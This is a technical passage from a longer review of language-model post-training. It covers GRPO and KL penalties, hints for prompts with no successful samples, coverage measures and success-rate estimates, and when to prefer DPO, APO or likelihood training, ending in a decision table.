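Push-down can also suppress useful tokens. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that GRPO suppresses uncommon uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for randomness made training collapse even faster, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Their method adds a penalty that protects an unlikely token in a failed response if its probability is more than 2% of the most likely token's. With it, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17% on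 five mathematics tests, 2.66 points above the best earlier method. The type of error also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, on the grounds that near misses are more useful for training than random mistakes.

### Does reverse KL hide rare solutions?

In the KL-penalised optimum, a rare correct approach stays rare relative to a common one. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) attributes reinforcement learning's poor pass@k results to this property. It also cites a theorem that the trained policy gives noticeable probability only to correct responses that already had noticeable probability under the reference. The theorem depends on the limited number of samples in training. The formula for the optimum can make a rare correct response common, as it did for C in the three-response example.

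SAGE keeps the reverse KL penalty but computes it against a modified reference distribution. The best version multiplies the reference probability by a bonus wherever the model's next-token prediction is very uncertain, because solutions often diverge there. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
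| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a forward KL penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the reverse KL penalty raised the reward during training but slightly lowered pass@256. Pass@256 should have risen if the penalty were the main thing keeping rare solutions from being sampled. The concentration probably comes mostly from expected-reward training itself, as in the earlier analyses of collapse.

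SAGE's gains are also modest. Its pass@256 is nearly the same as with a forward KL penalty, and standard deviations across the five seeds reached 6 points on some tests. Some evidence suggests that it recovers rare approaches. A keyword search found proof by contradiction in 3.3% of correct AIME solutions with SAGE and 0.8% with GRPO.

### When no sample succeeds

All of these methods have trouble when $p$ is close to zero. If $p$ is one in a million, a group of 16 samples contains no success 99.998% of the time. GRPO compares each response with the group average, so when every reward is zero it makes no update. MaxRL makes none either, because its $1/p$ weighting amplifies only the successes that were sampled. SERA may drop such a prompt, because it favours prompts likely to produce both successes and failures.

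Training on wrong answers does produce an update, but not a useful one. The average direction of pushing down a failed response is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ incorrect}\big]=\frac{\nabla p}{1-p},$$

which is almost exactly the tiny gradient that ordinary reinforcement learning would follow with unlimited samples. The failures show where the peak is not, and there are far too many wrong answers to find the right one by elimination. Shared parameters could still help if solving other problems teaches the missing skill.

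Prompts on which a model rarely succeeds are common. Out of 2,000 competition problems, *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) counted 147 that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts through training, with 8 samples at each step, and many went a long time without a correct response, especially with a weaker model. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (November 2026) adds that the rewards do not show which unsolved prompts are close to a first success. It calls giving graded credit to failed attempts an open problem.

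Qu and colleagues tested several ways to increase exploration on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Bonuses for randomness and looser limits on updates did not make more problems solvable, and both made the model's output increasingly random. Optimising pass@k directly made results worse as $k$ increased. They did not test MaxRL, but its gradient is a mixture of pass@k gradients and also vanishes when no attempt succeeds.

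Their own remedy, POPE, puts the start of a human-written solution in the prompt as a hint and asks the model to continue from there. The hint is the shortest opening tested that lets the model succeed at least once. Training uses equal numbers of problems with and without hints, and the model is never trained to reproduce the human text. The table shows success on the hard training problems without hints.

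| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Supervised training on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Supervised training on openings completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% |

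The first row shows that many of these problems were hard but not impossible. The model had no success on them in 128 attempts, yet solved them 0.6% of the time when tested again. These occasional successes allowed ordinary reinforcement learning to make considerable progress. Hints helped much more when training also included easy problems, because without hints it concentrated on problems the model could already solve. Hints also improved performance on new problems, raising pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, from 60.1% to 70.4% in the runs with 1,000 easy problems.

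Imitating the human solutions did much worse, even though all of them had high reward, and it reduced pass@1 on the 2025 AIME from the starting model's 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's long reasoning, and learning to copy them disrupted what the model could already do. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, supervised training on a stronger model's responses did about as well as DPO. A demonstration can supply the missing coverage, but likelihood training on it may still fail if the model cannot easily produce similar text.

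A hint in effect gives the model an easier prompt, under which the same high-reward responses are less rare. What the model learns must then transfer back to the original prompt. Qu and colleagues found that models often return to earlier steps while reasoning, and so practise parts of the solution that the hint had given them. When the researchers told the model not to repeat anything from the hint, it solved more problems with hints but did worse without them.

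Other 2026 papers differ in who writes the hint and when it is withdrawn. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from a failed attempt and a reference solution. The method uses these hints only when every attempt in a group fails, and it prefers hints whose benefit should carry over to the original question. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) puts hints at the steps where the model gets stuck and gradually removes them. Its lead in pass@k over ordinary reinforcement learning shrinks as $k$ grows, so part of the gain comes from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using hints to train a large model, adding partial solution sketches to hard questions and revealing less of them as the model improved.

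Some problems remain unsolved even with hints. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems with no successes and extracted the essential reasoning steps from verified solutions. Help based on these steps raised average accuracy from 0% to 46.9%, but 20 of the problems still had no successes. In such cases, the model may lack knowledge that the solution assumes. Qu and colleagues suggest that it may then have to learn from the solution directly, although imitation worked poorly in their own experiments.

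## How to tell which regime a task is in

Most preference data come without a program that can check answers, so practitioners have to estimate the peak's position from rewards, likelihoods and small experiments.

### The proposed measures

Tajwar and colleagues propose two measures: a divergence between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\exp(r^*)$, and the average density of the preference data under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both are hard to use for text.

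Turning $\exp(r^*)$ into a probability distribution requires summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Even the exact divergence may be a poor guide to the regime. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\exp(r^*)$ makes the best response only 2.7 times as likely as the worst, so nearly all the probability goes to worthless responses, which vastly outnumber the good ones. In the token bandit, the KL divergence from the reference policy to this distribution is about 11.4 for the misaligned peak and 11.2 for the aligned one. Dividing the rewards by 0.05 before exponentiating would change these divergences to about 17 and 12, so the gap between them depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

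The density of a response is easy to compute because the model supplies its probability. But the average probability over a dataset depends almost entirely on the shortest responses. If each token has a probability of 37%, a ten-token response has a probability of about one in 22,000, and a 200-token response about one in $10^{87}$. Averaging log-probabilities per token avoids this problem, though the result still contains no information about reward.

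Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that nobody can estimate a KL divergence from a data distribution whose probabilities are unknown. They also prove that the divergence over whole sequences can grow in proportion to their length. Their alternative is the coverage profile, the share of target responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target does:

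$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

In the three-response example, the penalised optimum at β = 0.2 gives C about 60 times its reference probability. The profile is therefore 0.60 for any $N$ up to about 60 and zero above that. Chen and colleagues prove that a small profile value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, with roughly $N$ samples, to match the target. Computing the profile requires the same unknown probabilities as computing the KL divergence, but its link to best-of-N suggests drawing samples and counting the good ones as a practical substitute.

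### Counting high-reward samples

Choose a reward threshold $\tau$ and estimate, for each prompt, the chance that a reference sample reaches it:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\ge\tau\big].$$

The threshold has to come from outside the samples. If it is the 90th percentile of the model's own rewards, 10% of samples will pass wherever the peak is. A better choice is the reward of a careful human answer or of a much stronger model's answer. The count of passing samples can still be misleading if the reward model scores unusual responses inaccurately, or if the best possible response is far better than the one used to set the threshold.

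If the reference policy produces a response above the threshold with probability $p(x)$, finding one takes $1/p(x)$ draws on average. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* applies this to optimal responses and defines response coverage as the average of $1/p(x)$ over prompts. If this average is $C$, best-of-N misses the optimum with probability at most $C/N$. A few very hard prompts can make $C$ huge while barely changing the average of $p(x)$.

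Suppose every prompt in one task has a 5% success rate, while in another task a tenth of the prompts have a 50% rate and the rest have zero. Both tasks average 5%, but 64 samples per prompt would solve 96% of the prompts in the first and only 10% in the second. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) also notes that pass@k depends on how success is spread over the prompts. *TailSFT* (2026) recommends measuring pass@k with about as many samples as training will draw per prompt, because this shows how often training will have a success to learn from. Learning on easier prompts may later raise the rate on harder ones.

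If no sample succeeds, the number of samples still gives an upper limit on the success rate. With a success rate of $p$, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 64 failures rule out rates above about 4.7% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 failures rule out rates above 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. It warns that seeing no cases does not prove there are none, and that the result depends on how thorough the detection method was. For a language model, the corresponding check is whether the reward model would score a good response highly if one appeared.

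No fixed rate separates a rare peak from one that is practically absent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a film quotation and rewarded only the exact words. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, and the lowest workable starting rate must depend on how many samples each step draws. Clay and colleagues add that an accurate reward with partial credit, such as one based on edit distance, can teach a behaviour that the model almost never produces.

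### Reward against N

Plotting the average reward of the best of $N$ samples for $N$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on makes a threshold less important. One large set of samples per prompt is enough for the whole curve, because one can draw smaller sets from it at random. If the curve soon levels off near the reward of a very good outside answer, the peak is probably aligned. If it is still rising at the largest $N$, better responses exist but are rarer.

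Without such an outside answer, a curve that levels off early could mean that the model already produces the best responses or that it has never produced anything close to them. Extending the curve by formula is also risky. If rewards followed a normal distribution, the best of 64 samples would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and one sample in 3.5 million would be at least 5 above. But real rewards may have a hard ceiling, or there may be a separate group of excellent responses that can't be predicted from a smooth curve.

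As $N$ grows, best-of-N also becomes more likely to select responses that the reward model overrates, so people or a second reward model should score some of the selected responses.

### Likelihoods and rankings

Comparing the average per-token log-probability of preferred responses in existing data with that of the model's own samples takes less work. Suppose the averages are −0.9 and −0.5. Over 200 tokens, a typical preferred response is then $e^{80}$ times less likely than a typical sample. The data are far from the reference policy, but the peak need not be, because the model may often give equally good answers in its own words. Unfamiliar formatting can lower the likelihood as much as unfamiliar content.

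One can also count how often the reference policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In the three-response example, the reference ranks 27% of pairs of different responses wrongly when A has the reward and 53% when C has it. If all three responses were equally good, the figure would be 50%. A low rate therefore suggests an aligned peak, but a rate near one half could mean either a rare peak or labels that are mostly noise. Differences in response length also distort the count, as they did for the wrongly ranked pairs in real preference data.

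### What coverage theory adds

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study how well the reference policy must cover other policies when it also generates the preference pairs. They prove that offline contrastive losses need global coverage in the worst case, meaning that for every policy $\pi$ and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

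A policy can put all its probability on one response, so $C$ has to be at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response. That is 100 in the three-response example and extremely large for text. For reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model and a KL penalty, the condition has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of the other two by 0.02 each, with β = 0.2. Both probabilities are then 10% lower than they should be, and the missing response receives the difference, however bad it is. In less extreme cases, moving probability outside the data can help. Song and colleagues show that when responses share features, DPO can correctly extrapolate to a best response that is missing from the data.

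Another check is to sample from the policy after DPO and measure its KL divergence from the reference on those samples. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds a penalty on this divergence to the DPO loss and needs no new labels. With Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO run in rounds, with new preference pairs in each. If the batches are large enough for the initial coverage, each round produces a policy whose samples are more informative for the next. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ pairs, compared with at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ for any method that uses only pairs from the reference policy. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $2.3C$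 compared with $100C$. $C$ measures coverage of features, so it can be much smaller than one divided by the probability of the best response. But $C$ appears in both expressions, so on-policy sampling still needs a first batch large enough to be useful.

These results compare sources of data. They do not say whether a contrastive loss would beat a likelihood-only one on the same responses.

A reassuring count at the start of training can become outdated. In an example from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, the trained policy loses coverage even though the reference policy needs at most six draws on average to find the best response. The count is therefore worth repeating during training on a fixed set of prompts. The paper's remedy for collapse is to reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at regular intervals.

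### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to answer factual questions in one line. It writes a good answer to each of 200 prompts, then draws 64 samples per prompt and counts a sample as a success if its reward is at least as high as the written answer's. On 120 prompts the average success rate is 30%, on 50 it is 2%, and on the other 30 no sample succeeds.

The overall rate of 18.5% would suggest an aligned peak, but the 30 prompts without a success could have rates anywhere from zero to 4.7%, so the company draws another 1,000 samples for each. Eighteen of them average a 0.5% success rate. The other 12 still have no successes, so their rates are below about 0.3%.

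The table shows what each success rate implies if a success has reward 1 and a failure has reward 0. The entries for Pref-FT and best-of-16 are for a judge that always prefers a success to a failure.

| | 30% success | 2% success | 0.5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs with one success and one failure | 42% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Chance that ten random pairs include one | 99.6% | 33% | 9.5% |
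| Success rate after Pref-FT | 51% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Success rate after training on the best of 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 7.7% |
| Success rate at the penalised optimum, β = 0.2 | 98% | 75% | 43% |

On the 120 easier prompts, copying the best of 16 samples would be enough, so there is little reason to add a negative gradient. On the 2% prompts, the penalised optimum is much better than either kind of likelihood training, but two thirds of the prompts would have no useful pair among ten random pairs. The company could instead match successes with failures from the 64 samples it already has, since about 73% of these prompts should have at least one success. It could also train on fresh samples as the policy improves. On the 0.5% prompts, a smaller β would raise the optimum further but would not increase the number of useful pairs. The last 12 prompts need hints or other help to produce samples that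 either loss can use.

### Own samples or existing data

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a quick test for whether to run DPO on a model's own responses or on an existing dataset. For each prompt, the algorithm takes two responses from the model and two from the dataset, and a preference model judges all four pairings between the two sources. The boundary score is the share of these comparisons that the model's own responses win. (A table caption in the paper defines it as the existing data's share, but that contradicts the algorithm and the results.) The algorithm recommends the model's own responses if the score is above 0.5 and the existing data if it is below 0.5.

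Sun and colleagues interpret the boundary as a transition between two stages of training. During "preference injection", the model needs diverse data to learn what people prefer. It then enters "preference fine-tuning", where it benefits more from high-quality responses.

They tested the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B after supervised training, and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). The existing data were UltraFeedback responses, and PairRM, a small model, labelled all the preferences. Each model had two rounds of DPO, with every combination of the two data sources. Gains are in percentage points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

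| Model at the start of the round | Boundary score | Gain from existing data | Gain from own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no DPO yet | 0.62 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr, no DPO yet | 0.40 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Phi-2, no DPO yet | 0.23 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3, after existing data | 0.66 | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Zephyr, after existing data | 0.66 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Phi-2, after existing data | 0.25 | +0.47 | −1.05 |
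| Llama-3, after own responses | 0.69 | +2.32 | +10.48 |
| Zephyr, after own responses | 0.58 | +8.52 | +5.46 |
| Phi-2, after own responses | 0.23 | +1.52 | +1.34 |

Choosing by the score gave the better source in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its score of 0.58 indicated using its own responses again, but the existing data helped more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with the existing data under a length-controlled measure. But the score also compares quality, so it is more likely that PairRM and the length-controlled measure differed on which responses were better.

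The score also indicated the correct choice in all six cases with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, though every score was below 0.5, so always choosing the existing data would have done as well. With SLiC-HF, another contrastive loss, it was right in eight of nine cases, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. In the ninth case, Llama-3 had a score of 0.66 after a round of training on existing data, but training on its own responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

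Another experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why quality alone is not enough. They trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.41 points, less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 for UltraFeedback.

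The boundary score is used to choose between data sources under a single loss. Sun and colleagues never compared DPO with Pref-FT, so a score of 0.40 is no reason to prefer one over the other. The score also doesn't locate the peak, because a model can beat a weak dataset 62% of the time and still almost never produce the best response.

Their results qualify the advice to sample on-policy when the peak is misaligned. Phi-2's own responses were usually worse than the existing ones, yet fresh samples helped it less. UltraFeedback includes responses from much stronger models, so it can cover good responses that Phi-2 rarely produces. In most of the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, the offline pairs came from the reference policy, so they lacked this advantage.

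### Choosing a loss by the quality of the preferred responses

A preference label only shows which of two responses is better, so the preferred one may still be worse than what the model normally writes. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model whose responses usually score 9 out of 10 and that trains on pairs scoring 8 and 6. Raising the likelihood of the response that scored 8 could make the model worse. They estimate that about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

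Anchored preference optimisation (APO) has a separate loss for each situation. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for β times the log-ratio of policy to reference on the preferred and rejected responses, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and is meant for preferred responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more, and is meant for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own.

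D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. One used existing UltraFeedback pairs, and another used pairs of the model's own responses. In the other two, the model wrote the rejected response and GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred one, either by making small improvements to the model's response (a method called CLAIR) or by writing a new answer. The table shows the average change on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 epochs. SFT is supervised training on the preferred responses, the same objective as Pref-FT.

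| Preferred responses | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, mostly worse than the model's | −1.63 | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| The better of two from the model | −0.91 | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revisions of the model's responses | −0.91 | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answers | +0.49 | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

The rule worked for the existing responses and the revisions. For pairs of the model's own responses, the rule is to use APO-zero, which had the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the better average. The rule failed for GPT-4-turbo's own answers, where supervised training beat every contrastive loss.

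This failure matters for the claim about misaligned peaks because GPT-4-turbo's answers had low likelihood under the model and the rejected responses had high likelihood, which is when the one-step calculation favours a negative gradient. The revisions had the same pattern of likelihoods, yet a contrastive loss did best on them. The difference is that a revision shared 43% of its distinct tokens with the rejected response, while a new answer shared only 24%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between the two responses, including differences unrelated to quality. Choosing a loss therefore requires looking at how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones, as well as at their likelihoods.

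Since a real dataset may mix both situations, they suggest choosing the APO loss for each pair, using a reward model to judge each response. They did not test this.

### A pilot run

A small trial of both losses directly tests which one suits the task. Each loss should get the same starting model, prompts, and number of tuning runs. The comparison should use the rewards of fresh samples rather than the likelihood of the preferred responses, since DPO can lower that likelihood while improving the model. If one method's true win rate over the other is 55%, about 800 test prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

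A pilot can still be misleading. Contrastive losses may look better in a short run and then deteriorate, so the pilot should include several checkpoints. A smaller model may also extrapolate more strongly than the one the company plans to train. Unlike an overall average, separate results for prompts with high, low and zero measured success rates would show whether the better loss depends on the position of the peak.

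### A decision table

The sample counts in the table are inferred rules of thumb, because no experiment has established cut-offs. Most real tasks include prompts that fall into different rows.

| Peak under the reference policy | Typical finding | First thing to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Several of 64 samples reach an outside threshold | Likelihood training on the best samples | **Tested** in the one-token bandit; the tie in Mode Length may reflect a ceiling |
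| Aligned, with worse existing data | As above, and the model's own responses usually beat the preferred ones | New pairs from the model | **Tested** as a choice of data by Sun and colleagues; **inferred** that likelihood training would then be enough |
| Rare, with pairs from the reference policy | A few successes in hundreds of samples | Fresh samples, a contrastive loss, or both | **Tested** in the token bandit and Min Length; **inferred** for real preference data, where nobody measured the peak |
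| Rare, with much better responses available | Few successes, and the preferred responses clearly beat the model's | A pilot of supervised training against a contrastive loss | **Tested**, with mixed results: supervised training won on GPT-4-turbo's own answers, APO-zero on its revisions |
| Rare, with checkable answers | Some prompts succeed only occasionally | Reinforcement learning with extra weight on hard prompts | **Tested** with MaxRL and SERA |
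| Practically absent | No success in thousands of samples | Hints, partial credit or demonstrations | Hints and partial credit **tested**, though mostly on less extreme cases; demonstrations gave mixed results |
| Practically absent, with no outside help | As above | Neither loss; collect better data first | **Inferred** from the vanishing gradient and the missing pairs |
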